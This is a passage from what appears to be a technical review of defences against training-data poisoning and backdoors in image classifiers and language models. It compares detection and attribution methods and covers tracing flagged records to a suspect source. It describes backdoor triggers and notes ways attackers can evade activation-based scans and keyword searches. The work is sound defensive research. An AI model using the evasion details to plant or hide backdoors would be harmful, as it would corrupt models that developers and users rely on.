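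*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean records vary equally in all directions. Suppose the clean records are spread evenly over the four points (±1, ±0.1). Whitening divides each coordinate by the clean records' spread in that direction, which leaves the horizontal values unchanged and multiplies the vertical ones by ten. The poisoned records move from (0, 2) to (0, 20), and v becomes vertical again. The poisoned records now score 256, compared with 9 or 25 for the clean records.

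The developer does not know which records are clean, so the method has to estimate their spread from the mixture of clean and poisoned records. It uses a robust estimate, which a small number of extreme records can barely change. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that an ordinary estimate fails because it includes the variance that the poison adds. Rescaling by that estimate makes the variance equal in every direction, so no direction stands out to reveal the poison.

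In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that some poisoned images produce activations that are hard to distinguish from those of clean images in the same class. To detect such images, their method, SCAn, treats an image's activations as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation caused by things like lighting or pose. It uses all the classes to estimate normal variation, then tests whether each class fits one identity or two. A class that fits two much better is probably poisoned.

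The method needs some data that the developer knows to be clean. Tang and colleagues tried amounts from 10% down to 1% of the training set. The method also assumes the variation is similar in every class. This is reasonable for faces or road signs, but a collection of news articles, code and forum posts has no obvious equivalent.

Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues got much worse results in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) when they tested three of these methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They deleted the training images each method flagged, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on images containing the trigger. Fully removing the backdoor would bring that accuracy to about 86%, the same as on ordinary images.

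| Attack and share of training data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | No result | 13.6% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | No result | 13.3% |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
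| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| 7. Clean-label, trigger only, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against the dirty-label attacks, even though Chen and colleagues had used it to detect other dirty-label attacks almost perfectly. Spectral signatures reversed most of the damage from the clean-label attacks but failed on three of the four dirty-label attacks. The near-perfect early results therefore did not extend to other attacks, even on a small image dataset.

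### Language models and data without classes

The image experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that poisoned records can leave a trace in a model's activations, but their methods all compare records within a class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", and a chatbot's training examples have no classes.

Newer methods for filtering fine-tuning data either compare all the examples with each other or score each one separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *GradSentry*. CUBE is the closest to activation clustering because it looks for clusters in the model's hidden activations. GraCeFul clusters the examples by their gradients (how each example would change the model's weights). GradSentry, their own method, also uses gradients but scores each example separately.

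#### How GradSentry scores an example

GradSentry looks at the weights of the model's output layer, which turn the final activations into predictions of the next token. The gradient for these weights is a large table of numbers, which the method computes as a sum over the tokens of the example:

G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the vector of final activations at token t, pₜ is the model's predicted probability for each possible token, and yₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The gradient therefore combines the activations with the model's errors.

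The method breaks G down into independent directions of change and measures how strong each one is. These strengths are called singular values. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest, divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes the *spectral entropy*:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. For example, with only two directions (and log 2 in place of log 16), shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would give H = 0.47.

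Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher than clean ones. In their account, a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example also trains the model to link the trigger to the attacker's response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The method plots how many examples have each score and sets the threshold at the dip between the two peaks. If there is no clear dip, it uses 0.7.

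This is a different kind of trace from the one in the image experiments. Activation clustering is used to find signs of what a network has already learned. GradSentry scores the examples before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the trigger, so its scores measure what an example would teach the model.

#### Results on poisoned fine-tuning data

The team used four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples and poisoned 10% of each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, to add a sentence with a malicious link in response to a trigger. They used four kinds of trigger, including rare words and a Biblical writing style. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 50% to 99.5% of triggered questions.

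The table shows the results for rare-word triggers. The precision figures follow from the recall and F1 scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Dataset | CUBE: recall / precision | GraCeFul: recall / precision | GradSentry: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 35% | 89% / 100% | 100% / 56% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |
| CoQA | 100% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
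| NQ | 100% / 55% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 95% |

CUBE found at least 98% of the poison with every trigger and dataset, which supports the claim that poisoned records leave a trace in activations. But it also flagged many clean examples. On CoQA, four out of five flagged examples were clean. All three methods reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero or almost zero, so these false positives matter less to a developer who only wants to filter the data than to one who is looking for the source of the poison. Hundreds of flagged clean examples could lead that search to the wrong website.

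On clean versions of the four datasets, CUBE still flagged an average of 27% of examples, GraCeFul 21% and GradSentry 3%. GradSentry did worse on WebQA, where it flagged 11%. An investigator who started with one of these lists would have suspects even if no one had attacked the dataset.

The amount of poison affected the two clustering methods most. Zhao and colleagues varied it from 1% to 90% of the data, and GradSentry found every poisoned example at every level. When more than half the data was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 score was 98.8%, while the clustering methods scored 50% or less. GradSentry was less precise when 5% or less of the data was poisoned, with an average F1 of 82.4%.

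The choice of layer also mattered when the team computed the same entropy score from other parts of the network on one dataset. Parts of the last layer worked almost as well as the output weights, but at several points in the middle layers the automatic threshold flagged all or nearly all examples. At some of these points a better threshold would have separated the poison well, with F1 scores above 90%, but a developer could not find that threshold without knowing which examples were poisoned.

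All the attacks in these tests taught the model to produce the same sentence with the same suspicious link. Zhao and colleagues say that this output dominates the gradient, so GradSentry may have detected the strange response more than the trigger. The tests did not cover pretraining or attacks whose responses look ordinary, such as the slight preference for one company that Graf and colleagues planted or the routine-looking installation step in Hu and colleagues' documents.

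*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still uses the older scores, applying spectral signatures to models of program code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. That share is far below the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments but far above the one in the 250-document study.

### Attackers who expect the test

One objection is that these methods only catch attackers who make no effort to avoid them. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering, because an attacker who supplies data does not control the network's design or training. Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) that poisoned and clean records separate for a wide range of published attacks, but showed that an attacker who anticipates the test can prevent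 that separation.

This objection is correct, so a scan that finds nothing does not show that the data is clean. Zhao and colleagues make only a limited claim for their method, GradSentry. It found all the poison in one attack they designed to evade it, but they did not test an attack that directly minimises its score.

A scan can still be useful against attackers who do not know about it or do not try to hide their records. It may also catch records contaminated by accident, such as by a faulty scraper, because they were not designed to evade detection, but the experiments above did not test this. A developer who has already seen the model misbehave can compare the training records with that failure instead of relying on a scan.

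### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a backdoor can be the same kind of pattern as those that occur naturally in the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, and the pictures were plausible. A classifier trained on these images became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, but a detector that flagged it would also have to flag many natural patterns.

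An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in the original dataset. Earlier researchers found that antlers have the same effect for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10. Both patterns behave like backdoors, although nobody planted them.

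Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors requires some assumption about the attack or the clean data. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn assume that the poison is separable in the network's activations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned records do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Each defence can fail when its assumption is false.

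#### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

The team proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that a record either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on records with the feature when exactly k other training records have it. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

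s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If g(10) were 40% and g(11) were 45%, the strength at k = 10 would be 5 percentage points. One more picture of grass barely changes how well a model handles grass, but one more picture of a rare dog breed can help a lot with that breed. A successful trigger must be strong at some k, because the model does not respond to it without the poisoned records and responds reliably with them. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then flag the attacker's trigger first.

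To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects a network's performance on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly improve performance on each other and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups.

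After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks in the earlier table. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two or three percentage points, partly because the method deleted many clean images. For attack 2, the team had to delete 20% of the images, and the method worked only after they trained on random samples of 30% of the dataset instead of half. Half the dataset contained more than enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was zero.

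A developer could not train a large language model 100,000 times, so the experiment mainly shows that a different assumption can work when poisoned records don't separate from clean ones in activations. The method could also miss a backdoor if two forums had each supplied enough poison to plant it, for the same reason it first failed on attack 2.

The natural-feature objection is weaker against an investigation than against a general scan. An engineer who knows that the SUDO string produces gibberish does not need to decide whether the pattern is natural, because the behaviour is unwanted either way. Provenance records also contain information that the images do not. If most of the cats in hats came from one new contributor in a single week, the developer would have reason to investigate that contributor, even though each picture looks normal.

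## Matching a suspicious behaviour to training records

A developer who has already seen the model misbehave can use that example to search the training data, which takes less guesswork about what the poison looks like than scanning for outliers. In the chatbot example, the engineers have a request containing the SUDO string and the gibberish that followed, so they can look for training records that produce similar activations. The second of the four claims is that this search works.

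### CalTrain: searching by fingerprint

Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), a team mostly from IBM, built an early system for matching suspicious behaviour to training records. The system, described in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, was meant to let organisations such as hospitals and banks train a model together without showing each other their data. Each participant encrypts its records and sends them to a shared server, which decrypts them only inside a protected area of the processor. The server rejects data from anyone who has not registered, but a registered participant can still send poisoned records, which nobody else can inspect. The team therefore needed a way to investigate failures without reading the training data.

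After training, CalTrain passes every record through the finished network and stores four items:

| Item | Content | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fingerprint: the record's normalised activations in the last hidden layer | Measuring how similar the record is to the failing input |
| Y | The record's label | Limiting the search to records with the label that the network wrongly gave |
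| S | Source | Naming the contributor |
| H | Hash | Checking what the contributor later hands over |

An investigation then goes as follows:

1. Pass the failing input through the network and save its activations and the wrong label.
2. Among the training records with that label, find the fingerprints closest to the failing input's.
3. Look up the sources of those records and ask the contributors for the originals.
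4. Compute the hash of each original and compare it with H.
5. Examine the originals for the cause of the failure.

The hash prevents a contributor from substituting a harmless record for the poisoned one. Gu and colleagues assume that all participants agree to cooperate with investigations, because the hash cannot force a contributor to hand over any record.

For example, suppose the engineers are investigating review B in the toy review network, a complaint that the network classified as favourable because it contained the odd string. B's activations are (0, 2, 3), or (0, 0.55, 0.83) when scaled to length 1.

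| Training review | Label | Source | Scaled activations | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Favourable | Forum 12 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.41 |
| Complaint | Unfavourable | Forum 12 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| Complaint with the string | Favourable | Forum 31 | (0, 0.32, 0.95) | 0.27 |

The record closest to B is the poisoned complaint from forum 31. The ordinary complaint is closer to B than the praise is, but the search skips it because a complaint labelled "unfavourable" would not have taught the network to call B favourable.

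#### The face-recognition test

Gu and colleagues tried the search on a face-recognition network that other researchers had already poisoned. When a picture of any person had a small stamp in the corner, the network identified the person as the actor A.J. Buckley. The team combined the poisoned training pictures with the pictures labelled "A.J. Buckley" in VGG-Face, a public collection of faces. They then looked up the nine closest fingerprints to each stamped test picture, and their paper shows the results for three people:

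| Person in the stamped picture | Nine closest training pictures |
|---|---|
| Ridley Scott | All poisoned |
| Eleanor Tomlinson | Poisoned pictures and three VGG-Face pictures of women mislabelled as Buckley |
| A.J. Buckley | All ordinary pictures of Buckley |

The last result is reasonable, because the network was right about Buckley and there was no failure to explain.

Because of the pictures of women, the team checked the whole class by hand. Of its 1,000 pictures, 49.7% showed Buckley, 24.3% had the wrong label, and 26.0% were no longer online. About a third of the pictures still online were therefore mislabelled, apparently by accident. A search that starts from a failure can find contaminated records as well as poisoned ones.

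Gu and colleagues blame both the poisoned and the mislabelled pictures for the mistake about Tomlinson, but they did not check this by retraining the network without the mislabelled ones. The stamp also made the network misidentify Scott, whose closest matches were all poisoned. The mislabelled pictures may have been close to Tomlinson's only because they showed women.

The paper's evidence is these three lists and one plot, in which the fingerprints of stamped training and test pictures overlap and both lie apart from those of ordinary Buckley pictures. Gu and colleagues do not report precision or recall. They also do not describe separate contributors in the test, so it does not show whether the source field would have led an investigator to the right contributor.

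### Poison Forensics: discarding innocent records

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start with all the training data and repeatedly discard a group of records that did not cause the failure. Like Baracaldo and colleagues, they work with groups because the effect of a single record is hard to measure.

1. For each record, estimate how the weights in the network's last layer would change if the network forgot that record.
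2. Split the records into two clusters, so that records with similar effects on the weights are together.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the network and have it forget the cluster.
4. Give each copy the failing input. If a copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original network was, discard the cluster it forgot.
5. Repeat with the remaining records until there is nothing left to discard.

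Retraining the network from scratch in every round would take too long, so the team instead fine-tunes the copy to give all classes equal probability on the cluster's records while keeping its answers on the other records correct. Step 1 uses the same idea, computing the gradient that would move the network towards an equal-probability answer for a single record.

Step 4 tests for responsibility. Shan and colleagues measure the network's confidence in the wrong answer by the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. A low loss means high confidence. The table shows average losses for two attacks on CIFAR-10.

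| Attack | Original network | After forgetting an innocent cluster | After forgetting a poisoned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: visible trigger, wrong labels | 0.09 | 0.02 | 6.91 |
| Bullseye Polytope: no trigger, correct labels | 0.61 | 0.39 | 8.81 |

For BadNet, these losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the wrong answer. Forgetting innocent records raises this probability slightly because poison then makes up a larger share of the training data the network retains. Forgetting the poison reduces it almost to zero.

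The team ran the method on 1,000 failures for each attack and dataset. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Trojan (the attack in the CalTrain test) | VGG-Face | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor, with eyeglasses as the trigger | Photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
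| Witches' Brew: no trigger, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Descriptions of program files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The poisoned records that the method missed had little effect on the attack. When the team removed the missed eyeglasses photographs and repeated the attack, the success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02%.

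#### Activations compared with effects on weights

Poison Forensics groups records by their effects on the weights, so its success is not direct evidence that investigators can use activations to match a failure to its cause. However, Shan and colleagues also adapted several defences that use activations.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the poisoned network. The team then flagged training records whose activations were close to those of the reconstructed trigger, much as CalTrain's search does. This method had 94.8% precision and 97.4% recall on the Trojan attack, which supports the small set of examples from Gu and colleagues. It found nothing in the eyeglasses and malware attacks because Neural Cleanse could not reconstruct a trigger. An investigator who has the actual failing input would not need to reconstruct one.

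Two other defences, which look for outliers in activations, did much worse on clean-label poison, with precision between 34% and 58% and recall between 43% and 80%. Neither starts from a specific failure, so this result counts more against general scans than against matching a failure to training records.

Poison Forensics also tests an attack that Tang and colleagues designed to make poisoned and clean images overlap in activations. The images did overlap, but the method still separated them by their effects on the weights, and its precision and recall fell by less than 4%. A search that relied only on activations could have missed this attack.

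#### Shared blame and false blame

Grouping records by effect could solve the problem of two forums that each supplied enough poison to plant the SUDO backdoor. Poison Forensics clusters records without using their source, so the documents from both forums would probably end up in the same cluster, and making the model forget that cluster would remove the backdoor. Shan and colleagues tested a related case in which an attacker tries to split the poison into two clusters. The poisoned records stayed together because they shared a trigger and a target, and for the Trojan attack, precision and recall remained at about 97% or higher.

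An investigator also needs to recognise failures that poisoning didn't cause, such as ordinary mistakes and wrong answers produced by inputs someone altered to fool the network. Making the network forget either cluster tends to change these wrong answers, so the method finds no innocent cluster in the first round and stops. It correctly stopped on every such failure in the team's tests.

Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause a failure that the method would trace to an innocent contributor. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action. They also note that blaming a contributor requires reliable provenance records, which their experiments did not include.

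The method may not transfer well to a chatbot, because it uses class labels and because the three dirty-label attacks in its tests poisoned 10% of the training data, a far larger share than in the 250-document study. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) argues that clustering also works poorly for models that complete program code, because attackers write the poisoned code to look benign.

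### Gradient-based data attribution

*Data attribution* means estimating which training records are responsible for a given behaviour. Many methods do this by comparing gradients, the weight changes that two examples would cause. An investigator can compute a gradient for a failure by treating the prompt and the bad response as a training example. If this gradient points in a similar direction to a record's gradient, training on the record would also have made the bad response more likely. TracIn, a method from 2020, multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. If the failure's gradient is (2, 1), a record with the gradient (4, 2) scores 10 and a record with (−1, 2) scores 0. TracIn can repeat this for copies of the model saved during training and add the scores. LESS, from 2024, first adjusts the training gradients to account for Adam, an algorithm that scales each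 weight's updates during training. It then compares only the gradients' directions, so a record does not score highly just because its gradient is large. Influence functions estimate what would happen if a record counted slightly more and the model then settled into a new optimum. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) gives the formula as −H⁻¹∇L(failure) · ∇L(record), where ∇L is a gradient and H is a large table of how the gradients change as the weights change. A negative result means that the failure would become more likely if the record counted more.

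These methods can give different rankings even when each is calculated correctly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated the effects of single training images on a small classifier precisely enough to rule out approximation error. The ranking after one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking after the model reached a new optimum, because the two calculations measure different effects of the same record. An investigator who gets different suspect records from TracIn and from influence functions therefore cannot assume that one of the lists is wrong.

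The same paper explains what similar activations say about a record's influence. Suppose a developer freezes every layer except the last, which multiplies the activations by a set of weights w. A training step that strengthens the model's response to a record with activations a changes the weights from w to w + ηa, where η is the size of the step. The model's response to a failing input with activations b then rises by

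η(a · b)

In the toy network, a · b is 11 for review B and the poisoned complaint, and 4 for B and the ordinary complaint, even though the ordinary complaint trained the network towards the opposite label. The calculation uses the record's activations but ignores its label. CalTrain partly corrects for this by searching only records whose label matches the network's wrong answer. A search among a chatbot's unlabelled documents needs another way to account for how each document affected the model's behaviour.

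Gradients do account for this, but they can be unreliable and can take a lot of computation. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace BadNet on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

### RepT: combining activations and gradients

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces a method for language models called RepT, short for Representation Gradient Tracing. RepT describes each example by a *signature*, which joins two lists of numbers from one layer:

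signature = [H, g]

One part, h, is the *hidden state* at the last token of the prompt, meaning the activations that the layer passes on there. It summarises the prompt just before the model starts to respond. The other part, g, is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. It describes how the activations would have to change for the model to give the recorded response. Because g contains one number per activation instead of one per weight, it is far smaller than the gradients that TracIn and LESS use.

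The two parts carry different information. If two records have the same prompt but different responses, H is identical for both because the model has not yet processed the response, so only g can distinguish them.

To investigate a failure, RepT computes a signature for the prompt and bad response, then compares it with every training record's signature by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The records with the highest similarity are the suspected sources of the failure.

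The investigator also has to choose a layer. The team runs a small set of examples through the model and picks the layer whose hidden states are least similar to those of the layer before, on the theory that this layer holds the most information about the task. If no layer is clearly the least similar, the team uses the last layer.

#### The backdoor test

The team fine-tuned three models on its 5,000 examples, which came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. In the poisoned 5%, the trigger "TY" came before the instruction and the response contained the insult "You are stupid!". After fine-tuning, more than 99% of new prompts with the trigger produced the insult.

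Each method took one such failure at a time and ranked the training examples by how responsible they seemed for it. The table shows the average share of poisoned examples among the top 10 and the top 250.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: top 10 / top 250 | Qwen 2.5 7B: top 10 / top 250 | Llama 3 8B: top 10 / top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.3% / 5.8% | 2.3% / 4.8% | 0.7% / 4.2% |
| TracIn | 3.8% / 6.2% | 6.0% / 6.5% | 2.5% / 5.0% |
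| LESS | 12.1% / 7.2% | 24.2% / 7.7% | 5.6% / 4.9% |
| RepT | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 99.7% | 100% / 99.9% |

A random list would be about 5% poisoned, so the gradient methods did little better than chance, except for the first few examples on LESS's list. The dataset contained 250 poisoned examples, so RepT found almost all of them from a single failure.

The gradient methods did better on other tasks in the same paper. In one, the team mixed 100 examples with factual errors into 900 correct ones. Some of the errors replaced Ag, the chemical symbol for silver, with Na, the symbol for sodium. Examples with errors made up 76% to 98% of the top 10 ranked by influence functions, but 35% to 43% of the top 100, compared with 94% to 98% of the top 100 for RepT. The team created these errors to imitate mistakes in scraped text, so the test also suggests that RepT can trace contaminated records.

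One reason for the gap is response length. A record's gradient is an average over its tokens, and the team found that short responses tend to have larger gradients. A method such as TracIn can therefore rank a short response highly whatever it contains. Gradient size can mislead investigators in other settings too. Nautiyal (2026) found in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* that ranking training steps by gradient size alone matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

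Removing either part of the signature made RepT worse at finding harmful training examples. RepT also did worse when it averaged over all the tokens instead of using the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response.

RepT was much faster than the gradient methods when fine-tuning updated all the weights of Llama 2 7B. It took 0.43 hours to trace harmful examples, compared with 140 hours for LESS. When fine-tuning updated only small add-on modules, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56 hours.

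These results come from small, curated fine-tuning datasets. Ordinary documents, such as those in the 250-document study, have no boundary between a prompt and a response, so an investigator would have to decide where in each document to measure the signature. If the investigator knows the trigger, the point just after it is a natural choice. Otherwise, they would have to try many positions.

Near-perfect matching on one backdoor does not guarantee the same result on others. Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RepT, report that default similarity-based methods can obscure the examples responsible for a particular behaviour, but that measures describing the behaviour more precisely could find them.

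### Would a text search have done as well?

The backdoor test compares RepT only with gradient methods, so it does not show whether the investigator needed activations. Every poisoned instruction began with "TY", and both poisoned responses printed in the paper contain "You are stupid!". An investigator who had seen one failure could have searched the training data for the insult and probably found most or all of the 250 poisoned records in seconds. The factual errors look almost as easy to find, because searching the 1,000 short examples for "Na" or another wrong answer would produce a list short enough to check by hand. The paper does not report trying either search, so this is an inference from its examples.

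Other researchers do include simple text searches in their comparisons. A common choice is BM25, which *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) uses as a baseline. BM25 scores each record by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. If the chatbot engineers used the failing request as the query, the SUDO string would count far more than "summarise" or "page".

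*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler baselines across several uses of language models. No method was best in every setting, and in some applications the baselines matched or beat data attribution. One of the baselines, a language model that classifies text by its content, could be a strong competitor to RepT for finding harmful training examples, which need not share any particular phrase.

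Jiao and colleagues also noticed that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured methods that detect shared words, so they paraphrased some of the data to reduce this overlap. A similar change to the backdoor test would better show what RepT adds beyond detecting shared words. The poisoned records could use varied triggers and responses, so that the failing prompt shared few words with the records that caused the failure.

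Text search would be weaker against some attacks that researchers have already tried. A Biblical writing style, one of the triggers in the GradSentry experiments, has no single phrase to search for. Altered images may contain no text.

Program code is another difficult case. Gao and colleagues point out that attackers can easily evade a keyword search by renaming parts of the code or rearranging its imports, while keeping its harmful behaviour. Their system, CodeTracer, works in three steps:

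1. A language model describes the unsafe logic in the failing code completion.
2. A separate code model turns the unsafe snippet and each function in the training files into vectors, and CodeTracer retrieves the files with the closest matches.
3. The language model reads each retrieved file and judges whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

CodeTracer compares individual functions because a few malicious lines would barely change the vector for a whole file. One poisoned post in a long forum thread could pose the same problem. For most attacks, the default setup had 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, and CodeTracer reports high accuracy with few false positives.

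The vectors in CodeTracer come from a different model than the one that misbehaved, so they can show that a training file resembles the bad completion, but not whether the poisoned model learned anything from it. RepT uses the misbehaving model's activations and gradients, so its matches depend on how that model processes each record. This could help when two records contain similar text but the model learned different things from them.

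Jiao and colleagues tested a version of that problem with harmful prompts by adding training examples that resembled the unsafe ones but contained safe responses, such as refusals. This made the attribution methods substantially worse at finding the unsafe examples. For the chatbot company, the equivalent would be the security blog that quotes the SUDO string as a warning. A text search would return the blog along with the poisoned documents. RepT might separate them, because the string is followed by gibberish in the poisoned documents and by an explanation in the blog. The backdoor test doesn't show whether it would, because the team added "TY" only to the examples it poisoned.

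## From flagged records to a suspected source

A scan for outliers and a search that starts from a failure both give the developer a list of flagged records. The developer can then look up each record's source and count how many came from each. According to the third claim, a bad source will supply more than its share of them. A large website will have many flagged records even if nothing is wrong with it, so the developer has to account for size when comparing sources.

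### The over-representation ratio

The *over-representation ratio* is a source's share of the flagged records divided by its share of all records:

ratio = (k / K) ÷ (n / N)

Here N is the number of records in the dataset and K is the number of flagged records, while n and k are the same counts for one source. If the flags fell on records at random, the source would have nK/N flagged records on average. The ratio is the actual count, k, divided by this *expected count*.

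Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 records from 200 sources, and a search flags 1% of them. A source with 5,000 records has an expected count of 50 flagged records. If it has 150, its ratio of observed to expected is 3.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for this excess. If every record has the same independent probability p of a flag, the standard deviation of the count is

√(np(1 − p)) = √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 7

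The source therefore has about 14 standard deviations more flagged records than expected by chance. The formula would understate chance variation if the source contained many near-copies. If its pages came in batches of ten copies and the search always flagged a whole batch or none of it, the standard deviation would be about 22 and the excess only 4.5 standard deviations. Counting each batch once avoids this problem.

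*MacroBase*, a system that explains outliers in a data stream by their attributes, uses a similar ratio. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017) defines it as the *risk ratio*, which here would be the rate of flags inside the source divided by the rate outside it. In the example, this is 3% ÷ 0.99%, or 3.03, so the choice between the two ratios makes little difference for a small source, but it matters for a very large one. If a source supplied half of all records, its over-representation ratio could not exceed 2, even if every flagged record came from it, while its risk ratio would have no upper limit.

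In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, the bad source, mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The advice caused the model to give harmful answers to other questions 18.72% of the time. They then ranked the records by several methods, removed the top 6,000 and retrained. The ratios in the table follow from their counts.

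| Ranking method | Financial records among the 6,000 | Ratio | Harmful answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 1.01 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 1.42 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 1.35 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 4,583 | 1.53 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 1.95 | 0% |
| Known source label | 6,000 | 2.00 | 0% |

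The financial dataset caused the problem, yet its ratio in the ranking by change in activations was only 1.35, so even a modest ratio can point to the source responsible. A developer might want to go from records to sources because, in this test, removing the records ranked highest by change in activations left harmful answers at 6.14%, while removing the whole source eliminated them.

### Subject matter as a rival explanation

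Now suppose that the source with 150 flagged records is a medical website, and that the search flags 2.8% of the records from other medical sources. A medical source with 5,000 records would have an expected count of 140, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a count of 150 is unremarkable. The search may have found medical text of every kind because the failing request was about a medicine.

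The subject of a record is a *confounder* because it affects both which source the record comes from and how likely the search is to flag it. Real rankings show large differences between sources that are unrelated to poisoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their effect on two language models' answers. For mathematical questions, the top of the ranking had ten times as many documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, as random sampling would produce. It had twice as many as expected from other sources of program code. Many of the influential documents showed how to carry out a similar calculation, which is a good reason for them to affect the answers.

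The same sources were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the models' answers less likely. A source over-represented at both ends may simply cover the same subject as the question, so it is less suspicious than one over-represented only at the top.

The relevant "subject" can include the style or format of a text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 categories by topic and format and added up each category's influence on Olmo 3. The model's answers to a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads. A developer investigating a strange answer about a family quarrel should therefore expect many flagged records from fiction websites.

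#### Comparing like with like

The developer can correct for subject matter by calculating the expected count one category at a time:

expected count = Σ n꜀f꜀

Here n꜀ is the number of the source's records in category c, and f꜀ is the rate at which the search flags other sources' records in that category. If only 3,000 of the website's 5,000 records were medical and the other 2,000 were recipes, which the search flags at a rate of 0.5%, the expected count would be 84 + 10 = 94. A count of 150 would then be almost six standard deviations too high, and the website would be a suspect again.

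The Georgia Tech team made a similar comparison to test its rankings. It made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category, which lowered the model's social reasoning score more than unlearning random documents from the same category did. If the random documents had come from the whole dataset, the team could not have ruled out that unlearning any literature would have the same effect.

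This correction can also hide an attack. If someone had poisoned most of the medical websites, the 2.8% rate would already reflect the poisoning, and each website would look normal beside the others. If the categories are very narrow, the suspected source may supply nearly all the records in its category, leaving little to compare it with.

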